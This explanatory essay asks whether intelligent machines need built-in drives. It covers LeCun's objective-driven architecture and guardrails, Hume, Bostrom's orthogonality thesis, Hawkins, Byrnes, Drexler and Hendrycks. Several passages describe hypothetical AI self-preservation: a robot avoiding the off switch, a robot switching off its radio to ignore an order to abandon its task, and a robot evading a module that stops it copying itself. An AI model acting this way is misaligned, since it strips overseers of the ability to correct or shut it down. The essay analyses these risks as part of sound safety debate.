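# Whether Intelligent Systems Need Built-In Drives or Can Act Flexibly from a World Model

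## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Animals have drives, such as hunger and fear, which make some states of the world better for them than others and shape much of their behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an intelligent machine needs something similar. Some think that a learned model of how the world works, plus a goal from a designer or user, is enough for flexible behaviour. Others think that intelligence requires drives, or that a capable machine will develop an urge to survive even if nobody builds one in.

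A delivery robot with a perfect map of an office building still needs a destination, because nothing in the map favours one room over another. If someone types in "reach the kitchen", the robot can work out a route, and if they change the goal to "reach the front door", it can work out another from the same map without relearning anything. The person supplies the goal both times. A rat in the same building would need no instructions, because hunger would drive it to the kitchen.

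### Planning with a model and a goal

A world model is a learned predictor of what state of the world follows from a given state and action, and the robot's map is a simple example. An objective is the function that a system's planning or training is meant to minimise or maximise. Engineers call it a cost if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. The planner is the part of the system that searches for actions whose predicted results score best on the objective. A supplied goal, such as "reach the kitchen", comes from outside the system for one task, and a user can replace it without retraining the world model.

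In symbols, the planner does this:

choose a(1), …, a(T) to minimise C(s(2)) + C(s(3)) + … + C(s(T+1)), where s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(1) is the present state, a(t) is the action at step t, f is the world model, C is the cost of being in a state, and T is how many steps ahead the planner predicts. For each candidate sequence of actions, the planner uses the model to predict the states it would lead to and computes their total cost. It then picks the sequence with the lowest total.

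Suppose the building is a single corridor with the front door at position 0, the kitchen at position 4 and the robot at position 2. The cost is the distance left to the goal, and the planner searches two moves ahead.

| Plan | Predicted positions | Cost, goal "kitchen" | Cost, goal "front door" | Cost, no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 3, 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 |
| Right, left | 3, 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 |
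| Left, right | 1, 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Left, left | 1, 0 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |

Changing the goal changes the cost of each plan, and so which plan is best, but the predicted positions stay the same. With no goal, every plan has a cost of zero, and a more accurate model would not make one plan better than another.

Shen, Meng and colleagues (2026) built something close to this robot in *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model*. Their world model predicts future camera images from the current image and a candidate path. The goal can be a photograph of the destination, a sentence or a pair of coordinates, and only the scoring changes with the type of goal. For a photograph, the system scores how closely the predicted view resembles it. For a sentence, a separate model scores how well the words fit the predicted view. In 25 real-world trials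 with each type of goal, the robot succeeded in 80% with photographs, 68% with sentences and 76% with coordinates. It was less flexible about buildings than about goals, since the researchers fine-tuned the model on recordings from each new environment.

For coordinates, the cost was the distance left to go plus a penalty for predicted views with something close ahead. The engineers added that penalty without the user asking for it, so a supplied goal is only part of an objective, and the rest can matter a great deal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, had a planner steer a simulated ball through a doorway to a spot shown in a goal picture. The planner worked with latent states, the internal numerical summaries of images in which many world models make their predictions. Its cost was the difference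 between the predicted summary and the summary of the goal picture. This cost was low when the ball was just across the wall from the goal, so the planner tended to leave it there. They then trained a small addition to the cost, mainly on the order of views along successful runs, and left the world model, the goal pictures and the planner's settings unchanged. Success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 test cases, which shows that most of the earlier failures came from the scoring and that the world model was already good enough.

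Definitions differ on whether a world model includes the goal. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its predictions of how the environment may change, and treats the goal as an optional input. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), includes a predicted reward in the model's output. The difference matters because a model that has learned to predict the reward for one task has that task built into it. According to *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026), the leading systems that plan in latent states generally have this problem, and their knowledge transfers poorly to new tasks. The model described in *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) avoids it by learning from recordings of observations and actions without reward labels, so the goal enters only when the planner runs. Whether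 a robot can take on a new task without relearning anything therefore depends on its design, and many working systems with world models cannot.

### The Markov decision process

The planning formula assumes that each action has one certain result. The more general setting is the Markov decision process, which has four main ingredients:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
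- a reward, which is a number for each step.

"Markov" means that the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. If the kitchen door sticks one time in ten, pushing it leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the corridor with probability 0.1.

Because results are uncertain, a fixed list of actions is no longer enough. The agent needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected value of r(1) + γr(2) + γ²r(3) + …, where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A cost is the negative of a reward.

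A Markov decision process without its reward and discount factor is a controlled Markov process. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment this way and defines a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with an error below some bound. It states goals separately, as conditions such as "this state must eventually hold", which can be chained into longer tasks. Under these definitions, knowledge of the world and preference over its states are separate mathematical objects, and planning requires both.

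### What counts as a drive

A drive is a standing, built-in signal that makes some states better than others for a system, whatever its current task. In the planning formula it would be a second term in the cost:

C(s) = C_goal(s) + C_drive(s)

The user can replace the first term at will, while the second stays. If the engineers add a penalty that grows as the battery runs down, a robot heading for the front door with a nearly flat battery may go to the charger first. This penalty is close to hunger and counts as an organism-like drive, meaning one of the kind that evolution gave animals, such as hunger, self-preservation or dominance. A standing penalty for blocking a fire exit is also a drive, but no animal has one like it. People who say that machines need no drives usually mean organism-like ones.

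### Three questions in one

"Do machines need drives?" can mean at least three things, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

The question can also be read as asking whether an intelligent system needs any objective at all. A planner does, as the column of zeros in the table shows. But a system can be useful without being a planner. A weather model predicts rain without preferring sunshine, and people decide what to do about the forecast. Training the model does minimise its prediction error, but that error measures how accurate the forecasts are, not how desirable the weather is. Whether a highly intelligent system could work this way is disputed.

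The question can also mean whether the system needs drives like an organism's. The corridor robot has an objective but nothing resembling hunger or fear. To show that an objective is not enough, someone would have to find a case where supplied goals fall short. Two candidates are learning the model in the first place and knowing what to do when no instruction has arrived. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent defender of designed objectives, does not oppose built-in signals as such. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes an architecture that includes a hard-wired cost for basic needs like pain and hunger.

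The question can also mean whether organism-like drives will appear without being built in. A designer could leave self-preservation out of a delivery robot's objective and still end up with a robot that protects itself, because it can't deliver anything once someone switches it off. Proof that drives are unnecessary would not rule this out. Watching the robot may not settle whether it has such a drive, since a robot that avoids the stairs might be protecting itself or only its delivery. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on intervention to distinguish a system that only appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores it. For example, one could cancel the delivery and see whether the robot still avoids the stairs.

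### Hume, Hull and the orthogonality thesis

The philosophical version of the dispute is much older than computers. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reasoning discovers what causes what, but knowing how a cause and its effect are connected gives no motive to a person who is indifferent to both. In Hume's view, the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason only directs it.

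This is the same point as the column of zeros. Hume's argument supports the need for some objective, but it gives no particular support to organism-like drives, because his "passions" cover far more than hunger and rage. They include calm desires, such as kindness to children or a general appetite for good, which he thought people mistake for reason because they cause so little commotion. He did, however, count the love of life among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures". He also noticed that people want some things only as means, and stop wanting them when they learn that the means will not work. Such things are now called instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal. A final goal is one that it pursues for its own sake.

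Two centuries later the Yale psychologist Clark Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), put drives into an equation. The tendency E to perform a learned response was a product of five factors:

E = D × V × K × J × H

D is drive, V reflects the intensity of the stimulus, K the amount of food on offer, J the delay before the food comes, and H the strength of the habit. Hull proposed that the hunger drive rises with time since the last meal and peaks at about 59 hours, after which starvation weakens it. Because the factors multiply, a drive of zero means no response, however strong the habit. Hull also made learning depend on drives. He held that a response becomes attached to a stimulus when the response coincides with a drop in the signals of some need. Under his theory, an animal without drives would neither learn nor act.

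Hull's rival, Edward Tolman of Berkeley, concluded from maze experiments that rats build "cognitive maps", which they can learn before they have any use for them. In the planning formula, Tolman's map corresponds to f, the part that can be reused for a new goal. A habit in Hull's sense ties a stimulus to a response, so it has no such part. But Tolman's rats still needed hunger or thirst to give them a goal.

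The modern debate about AI starts largely from the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a search for good plans can serve any end. A very capable machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold very complex goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

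One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that some of its goals were mistaken and drop them. Hume's separation of belief from motive would answer this, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He points out that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever other faculty makes people respond to moral or rational truths. He also says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a machine the goal one wants may be hard in practice. If the thesis is right, human-like motives do not come automatically with intelligence. But it covers only agents that have final goals, so it leaves open whether something could be intelligent without any.

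Bostrom paired the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. So a machine with no built-in drive to survive might still act to survive.

### Four positions

The current debate has four main positions, some of which are compatible. For example, a person could believe both that designed objectives are enough to make a machine flexible and that a machine with such objectives will try to preserve itself.

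- A world model and designed objectives are enough: designers write the objective, including guardrails (terms or constraints meant to rule out harmful actions whatever the task), users supply the goals, and the machine has no urge to survive or dominate because nobody gave it one.
- Intelligence needs no goals of its own: a system can predict, explain and answer questions with no stake in what happens, and people can supply whatever goals there are.
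- Intelligent behaviour depends on drives: unless some states are better or worse for the system itself, it has no basis for learning what matters or for acting when nobody has told it what to do.
- Any goal brings self-preservation with it: a capable enough planner will protect itself and gather resources in the service of almost any final goal, whether or not anyone built in a drive to do so.

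## The view that a world model and designed objectives are enough

The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on neural networks. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he said that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains and that people should welcome this. His confidence rests on an argument about where the urge to survive and dominate comes from and on a design for a machine whose makers write its objectives.

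### Intelligence without a survival instinct

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the argument in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay for Scientific American's blog network. In science fiction, a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, as when HAL turns on the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Zador and LeCun thought people who fear such computers confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance.

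On their account, intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals, natural selection supplied both the intelligence and the goals. It favoured intelligence, as it favoured horns and sharp claws, because these traits helped animals survive and reproduce, and it built the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled", they wrote, so a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

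Zador and LeCun suggested that people find this hard to accept because they are primates, and among primates intelligence was a route to social dominance. A species descended from elephants or orangutans might see no such link. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though competing males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence.

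The most useful part of this comparison is the contrast between the sexes, since male and female elephants presumably differ far less in intelligence than in how much they fight for rank. This is decent evidence that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance. It is not evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive, because all of these animals look for food and avoid danger. For survival, the argument rests entirely on AI's different origin. That origin rules out one way a machine could come to protect itself, but an engineer might still add a protective drive, or self-preservation might arise as an instrumental goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed LeCun on this last possibility in a public exchange in 2019.

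The essay's premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Zador and LeCun drew the more reassuring conclusion that people get to choose the goals. They still expected harm from AI, particularly from weapons and lost jobs, but thought that people alone would be to blame.

### The modules of LeCun's architecture

People can choose a machine's goals only if its design includes a place to specify them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a design with a separate module for each function. It is a position paper, and LeCun writes that almost all of its ideas come from earlier work and that he is proposing a way to combine them.

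| Module | What it does | In a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from sensor signals | Works out from camera images that the robot is in the corridor |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from proposed actions | Predicts that a push will open the kitchen door |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | Compares pushing the door with going round |
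| Short-term memory | Keeps past, present and predicted states with their costs | Holds a record of how far the last detour drained the battery |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules for the task at hand | Turns "take this to the kitchen" into settings for the other modules |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is for the agent, by a fixed rule | Gives a high score to an overheating motor |
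| Critic | Learns to predict the intrinsic cost still to come | Gives a high score to starting a long trip on a low battery |

LeCun proposes a single world model that the configurator adapts to each task, so that the agent can use what it learns in one task in the next. With only one model, the agent can deliberate about only one task at a time. He also suggests a separate, simpler model of the agent itself, because the effects of its own movements are easier to predict than the rest of the world.

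The intrinsic cost and the critic together form the cost module, which contains everything that makes one state better than another:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u1·IC1(s) + u2·IC2(s) + …

TC(s) = v1·TC1(s) + v2·TC2(s) + …

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, for "trainable cost", is the critic. Each numbered term gives the agent one behavioural tendency, and the configurator sets the weights u and v so that the agent concentrates on different things at different times. LeCun wants the terms of the intrinsic cost to be immutable by learning or outside interference, because otherwise the agent might drift into bad behaviour. He is also wary of letting the configurator vary the u weights in complicated ways, since some of those weights could apply to safety terms.

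The critic learns from past experience stored in memory, where each record holds a time, the state and the intrinsic cost at that moment. During training, the critic takes an old state, predicts the intrinsic cost some time later, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded costs. If flat batteries tend to follow long detours, the critic learns to score the start of a detour as bad, and the robot no longer has to simulate the whole trip to predict the problem. The configurator can also direct the critic towards a subgoal within a larger task.

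A user's request enters through the configurator, which LeCun calls the "most mysterious" part of the design. He does not specify how it would break a complex task into subgoals that the agent can achieve one at a time. The design therefore defines where objectives go, but how a person's request becomes an objective for the machine to minimise is its least developed part.

### One planning cycle

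Suppose the configurator has set the robot's task as reaching the kitchen, and a chair is standing in the way. LeCun's planning cycle, which he calls Mode-2, then runs like this:

1. Perception turns the camera images into a latent state, and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a first sequence of actions, such as driving straight ahead.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, including a collision with the chair.
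4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. The collision makes the total high.
5. The actor revises the sequence. The modules are differentiable, which means that the system can calculate how a small change in each action would raise or lower the total, and it shifts the actions in the direction that lowers it. It may go round steps 2 to 5 many times before it settles on a path past the chair.
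6. The robot carries out only the first action or two, perhaps a slight turn to the left, and then starts again from what its cameras now show.
7. The memory stores the states and costs for training the critic.

Control engineers have long used this scheme, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns the world model and part of the cost function. The robot replans after every action or two, so if someone moves the chair, the next plan takes account of it. When the choices are discrete, such as left or right, the actor can't adjust an action in small steps and would have to use another kind of search.

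### Fast policies and long plans

Planning every action this way would be slow, so LeCun adds a second mode in which a policy module goes straight from the state to an action. He compares this mode to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1", which is fast, automatic thinking, and planning to "System 2", which is slow and deliberate. The machine first solves a task by planning, then trains the policy module to match the planned action in each state. After enough training, the robot can steer round chairs without simulating anything, much as a person learns to drive without thinking about each movement. Several policies can run at once, and a policy can also give the planner a good starting plan.

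Compiling plans into policies has a drawback that affects the whole view, because in the fast mode the agent chooses its action without using the world model or the cost module. The objective then influences its actions only through the plans that the policy learned to copy. If an engineer adds a new safety term, the planner will take it into account in the next cycle, but a policy trained on older plans is roughly a habit in Hull's sense and will not change until it trains on new ones.

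For long tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. His example in the 2024 lecture is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level's objective is to reduce the distance to Paris, and its plan includes being at the airport. That predicted state sets the objective for the level below, which is to reduce the distance to the airport, and the lower level plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. In principle this continues down to individual muscle movements. The upper levels can look further ahead because they ignore details, such as which traffic lights will be red. Reaching the airport is an instrumental goal that the planner produced from the objective of getting to Paris, and a machine of this kind would produce many such goals.

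In 2022, LeCun described hierarchical planning as largely unsolved. Two years later, he listed training a model with several timescales on "toy planning problems" among his current projects.

### Prediction in latent space

LeCun regards learning the world model as the main obstacle to progress. A model that tries to predict the next frames of a video must guess the texture of a carpet or the ripples on a pond, and no realistic amount of data makes such details predictable. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which does not try to predict the image at all. One encoder turns the present observation x into a latent state s_x, and another turns the later observation y into a latent state s_y. A predictor then tries to get from the first summary to the second, with the error

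E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures the difference between the actual and the predicted summary, and z stands for whatever the present cannot reveal about the future. In LeCun's example, a car is approaching a fork in the road. The summaries record its position and speed and leave out the trees along the road, while z is 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. When the model serves for planning, the action is a further input to the predictor.

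If training only minimized prediction error, the encoders could reach zero error by ignoring their inputs and giving every image the same useless summary. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, training must also make the summaries as informative as possible about the observations and minimize the information in z, so that the predictor can't simply copy the answer from z. VICReg, one method he recommends, keeps each number in the summary varying from example to example and penalizes redundancy between the numbers.

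In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the technologist James Manyika, LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount without using the position or speed of individual molecules. He argues that science, and probably intelligence, is rooted in finding which information is useful for prediction and dropping what nobody can predict.

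None of the terms in this training refers to food, danger or a task. The model keeps what is informative and predictable, whether or not it matters to the agent. This is the best technical support for treating knowledge and goals as separate parts, but LeCun qualifies it in the 2022 paper because what helps prediction is not always what a task needs. A hairline crack in a jug may barely affect the next few frames, but it matters to a robot about to fill the jug. He therefore suggests adding prediction targets that push the model's summaries towards information useful for a class of tasks. He also doubts that observation will always be enough. In a complex environment, the agent may have to seek out situations that its model predicts badly, and he writes that this may require built-in motivations such as curiosity. He calls how much a machine can learn by observation alone the "main open question".

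### Objective-driven AI

By 2024 LeCun was calling the approach "objective-driven AI" and presenting it as a route to safety. In his lecture, the machine has a task objective, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable safety terms applied to every predicted state along the way. The machine acts by finding the sequence of actions that minimises all of these objectives together.

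In a made-up example, a robot starts at the front door, position 0, and has to reach the kitchen at position 4. A visitor is standing between positions 0 and 1. The robot has two steps, and in each it can move one position slowly or two positions fast. The task cost is the distance left at the end, and the guardrail adds 10 for each step in which the robot passes a person fast.

| Plan | Predicted positions | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
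|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 2, 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast, slow | 2, 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Slow, fast | 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow, slow | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With only the task objective, the robot would rush past the visitor. With the guardrail, it passes slowly and then speeds up, though nobody wrote a rule for this. LeCun prefers objectives to programmed behaviour because a programmer has to anticipate each situation, whereas a planner with a suitable objective can adapt when conditions change.

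LeCun contrasts objective-driven systems with large language models, whose developers shape their behaviour in advance by fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples or ratings of good answers. His slogan in the lecture *Learning Abstractions* is "By design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning can cover common questions, he says, but there are always many rarer ones that it misses. An objective-driven system would apply its guardrails each time it plans, including in situations that its makers never thought of. Its makers could also read the objective, change a term and see the effect in the next plan, without retraining the world model.

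The promise covers less than the slogan suggests, because it applies when the machine plans but not when it uses a compiled policy. It also depends on numbers that someone has to choose. If the penalty in the example were 0.5 instead of 10, the robot would rush past the visitor, because saving one unit of distance would be worth more than the penalty. There is also some tension between an objective that people can edit and one that is immutable. The most natural reading is that users change the task, while designers write the guardrails once and lock them. A mistake in a guardrail would then be hard to change too.

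LeCun proposes getting objectives right through trial and error in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments. He points out that societies already design objectives for people and for "superhuman entities" through law-making. Legislators can usually amend a law after someone finds a loophole, so the comparison applies to machines only if their designers can find the loopholes in testing or can still correct the machine afterwards.

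The lecture also contained a much stronger claim, that ordinary language models are "doomed". If each token, or piece of text, has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 1% and n is 500, the probability of a correct answer is less than 1%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. A system that generates many candidates and selects the best, which LeCun describes in *Learning Abstractions*, avoids this problem. In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things that language models are not good for. *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 he acknowledged that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, and pointed instead to household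 chores that a ten-year-old can do without training and robots still struggle with. The case for guardrails does not depend on the claim that language models are doomed, because it concerns how to control a capable machine, not how capable language models can become.

### The drives in the design

Someone who knew only the 2019 essay might expect LeCun's machine to have no drives. In fact he hard-wires quite a few. He opens the 2022 paper by saying that he wants machines whose behaviour comes from intrinsic objectives, in preference to external rewards, and he puts "basic behavioral drives" in the intrinsic cost. His suggestions include:

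- pain, hunger and "instinctive fears", with high costs for excessive force on the body, low energy reserves and dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity;
- a low cost for standing up, to get a legged robot to walk;
- curiosity about new situations, and satisfaction in having an effect on the world;
- pleasure in human company and praise, and something like empathy, with a low cost for seeing joy in nearby people and a high one for seeing their pain;
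- discomfort when wielding dangerous tools.

LeCun also writes that such agents "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". Pain and pleasure would come from the intrinsic cost, which he compares to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion. Fear and elation would come from the critic, because they depend on anticipating an outcome. His claim is about what the parts do, and he declines to speculate about whether such a machine could be conscious.

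All of these terms are drives, and pain and hunger are clearly organism-like. In the 2022 design, they take priority over a user's task. LeCun writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise its intrinsic cost over the long run, so the user's task is a temporary objective that the configurator sets. The 2024 lecture gives more prominence to the task and the guardrails, but its architecture diagram still contains an intrinsic cost that measures "discomfort". LeCun therefore agrees with many of his critics that an autonomous machine needs built-in signals of good and bad. He rejects a drive to dominate, and the idea that a will to survive comes with intelligence.

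However, a drive to survive is not very different from the drives that LeCun accepts. Natural selection gave animals pain and hunger because these kept them alive, and engineers would give them to robots because they keep robots working. The 2019 essay's separation of intelligence from survival therefore depends on designers' choices, and LeCun's own list of drives partly undoes it. Suppose a robot predicts that someone is about to switch it off. If its hunger term treats being off as having no energy, the robot has a reason to avoid the switch, even if nobody intended that, whereas a term that ignores states in which the robot is off gives it no such reason. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticised the intrinsic cost on related grounds in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

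### AMI Labs and LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to build world models at his own company. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding. He already used the name AMI at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he said he preferred it to "artificial general intelligence" because human intelligence is quite specialised, and that he pronounces it like the French word for "friend".

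AMI Labs' plan follows the 2022 design. On its website, the company describes world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data, predict the consequences of actions and allow a system to plan "subject to safety guardrails". It hopes to sell to industries where reliability matters most, such as process control and healthcare. The description includes the guardrails from the 2022 design but does not mention hunger, curiosity or empathy.

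LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are both deeply concerned about AI's risks. LeCun blamed that year's incidents with rogue agents on badly designed sandboxes and said the agents had done what people asked of them. 金融界 reported that he said in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks.

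This is consistent with what he and Zador wrote in 2019. If a machine has only the goals that people give it, then harm done by the machine is a sign of bad engineering. But even if good engineering would prevent the harm, developers may not do it, and his plan for getting objectives right relies on sandboxes that successfully contain the machine. AMI also has no product yet to judge by. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

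## The view that intelligence needs no goals of its own

LeCun would still hard-wire pain, hunger and curiosity into his machine. Other researchers go further and argue that intelligence needs no goals at all, and that motives belong in a separate part of the system or with the people who use it.

### Hawkins's map and Byrnes's judge

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and later turned to neuroscience, bases his argument for this view on the structure of the brain. He holds that the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, produces almost everything people call intelligence, from vision to engineering, by learning a model of the world. He compares this model to a map, which can help someone do good or harm but "has no motivations on its own".

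Motives come from older brain areas. When an animal is hungry, the signal starts there, and the neocortex supplies two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The older areas link tigers with danger and release chemicals that make the animal reject the route across the field. Hawkins thinks engineers could copy the neocortex without the older areas, and that a machine would have drives only if its designers deliberately added them. He also thinks a runaway machine would have to obey its first order while ignoring all later ones, and seize enough resources that nobody could stop it. He considers both unlikely.

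Neuroscientists might object to the anatomy, since birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex. Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's intrinsic cost, thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He draws the line between a large system that learns from scratch, which includes the neocortex and the hippocampus, and a steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He also agrees that goals and intelligence are separate. His objection starts from a remark of Hawkins's own, that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. To build a colony, a robot needs something that approves some plans and rejects others. Byrnes calls this the judge, and he works through what it would have to do:

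1. The judge has to be fairly simple. If it were an intelligent machine that understood the world, it would need motives of its own, and the problem would start again.
2. The robot has to find subgoals. The colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there is none left. As the robot thinks of ways to get some, the judge must favour the promising ideas, although it has no notion of what a lubricant is.
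3. The judge therefore has to memorise values. When the robot imagines an oxygen machine leading to a finished colony, the judge marks "oxygen machine" as good, and later does the same for the gear and the lubricant. The critic in LeCun's architecture has a similar job.
4. All these values derive from an initial judgement that the colony is good. Byrnes does not know what code would express that, and he calls it a wide-open problem.

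Byrnes sees two ways for the judge to go wrong. Its basic rule might not match what people want, as when a company tells a machine to raise its share price and the machine hacks the stock exchange. Or its memorised values might drift away from the values the rule would assign to the actual results. Byrnes's example of drift is Hawkins, whose book describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and recommends doing so.

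The judge could also lead a robot to ignore a second order without anyone designing it to. Suppose mission control is about to radio the robot to abandon the colony. Until someone changes the judge, it will score any future without a colony as bad, so switching off the radio will score better than listening. Hawkins expects designers to add safety features, like the system that brakes a car when the driver is about to hit something. Byrnes supports these, but a robot, unlike a car, may look for ways around them. A simple module that stops a robot from copying itself would have to withstand a robot far cleverer than the module, unless the judge also made the robot want to keep the module.

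One reply to Byrnes is that the judge could be a trained neural network, which might recognise good plans without having motives. He accepts this, but someone would still have to choose the training examples, and he doesn't know which ones would work. The map argument still holds despite his criticism, but only for the map. It doesn't show whether a robot that builds colonies is safe, because such a robot must also have a judge.

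### Drexler's resource frame

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar position by looking at how developers make AI. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) contrasts the "creature frame", which treats an advanced AI as a single being that pursues its own ends and resists limits, with the "resource frame", which treats AI as a pool of abilities that people can shape and combine.

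Like Zador and LeCun, he traces animals' survival drives to natural selection and argues that AI has a different origin. He adds an account of what developers select for instead. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and researchers keep the designs and training methods that work best. At no point is the system's own persistence the thing being optimised. As a result, much that an organism cannot do without is optional for an AI system:

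| Feature | Why organisms need it | Why AI can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The species would die out | Engineers can build and copy systems |
| Self-modification | Growth, healing and learning depend on it | Engineers can update a system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | Users can start a system when they need it |
| Acting on the world | Survival depends on it | A system can wait for a request |

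Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", in which the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. It can gain experience without becoming a lasting individual. For example, in a fleet of robots that share updates, each robot benefits from what all the others have encountered, and the shared knowledge persists.

He accepts that AI can behave like a creature, since language models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns. But he thinks this behaviour depends on training and design, so developers can change it. He worries more about systems that people select for being pleasing, as with social media feeds that hold attention and damage judgement.

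For large projects, Drexler proposes to divide the work as organisations do. If a city wanted flood defences, some AI systems would draft rival plans and others would criticise them. Officials would choose a plan, and other systems would carry out parts of it, each with a fixed budget and limited authority, while others monitored the results. Every system could be as intelligent as possible, since the limits apply to authority and resources. This resembles LeCun's separation of modules, except that people choose the plan and no single system controls all of it.

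Drexler says that his opponents have the harder case to prove, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only one workable design that does not. This is right if the question is whether danger is inevitable, but it is less helpful for predicting what will happen, because developers may not choose the safe design. Byrnes doubts that people will settle for AI that only serves as a tool, because they want robots and a world without work.

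### Selection among AI systems

Drexler's argument depends on selection continuing to favour usefulness. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it would come to favour selfishness instead. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. Hendrycks said AI systems meet all three because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he concluded that competition between companies would tend to produce selfish AI.

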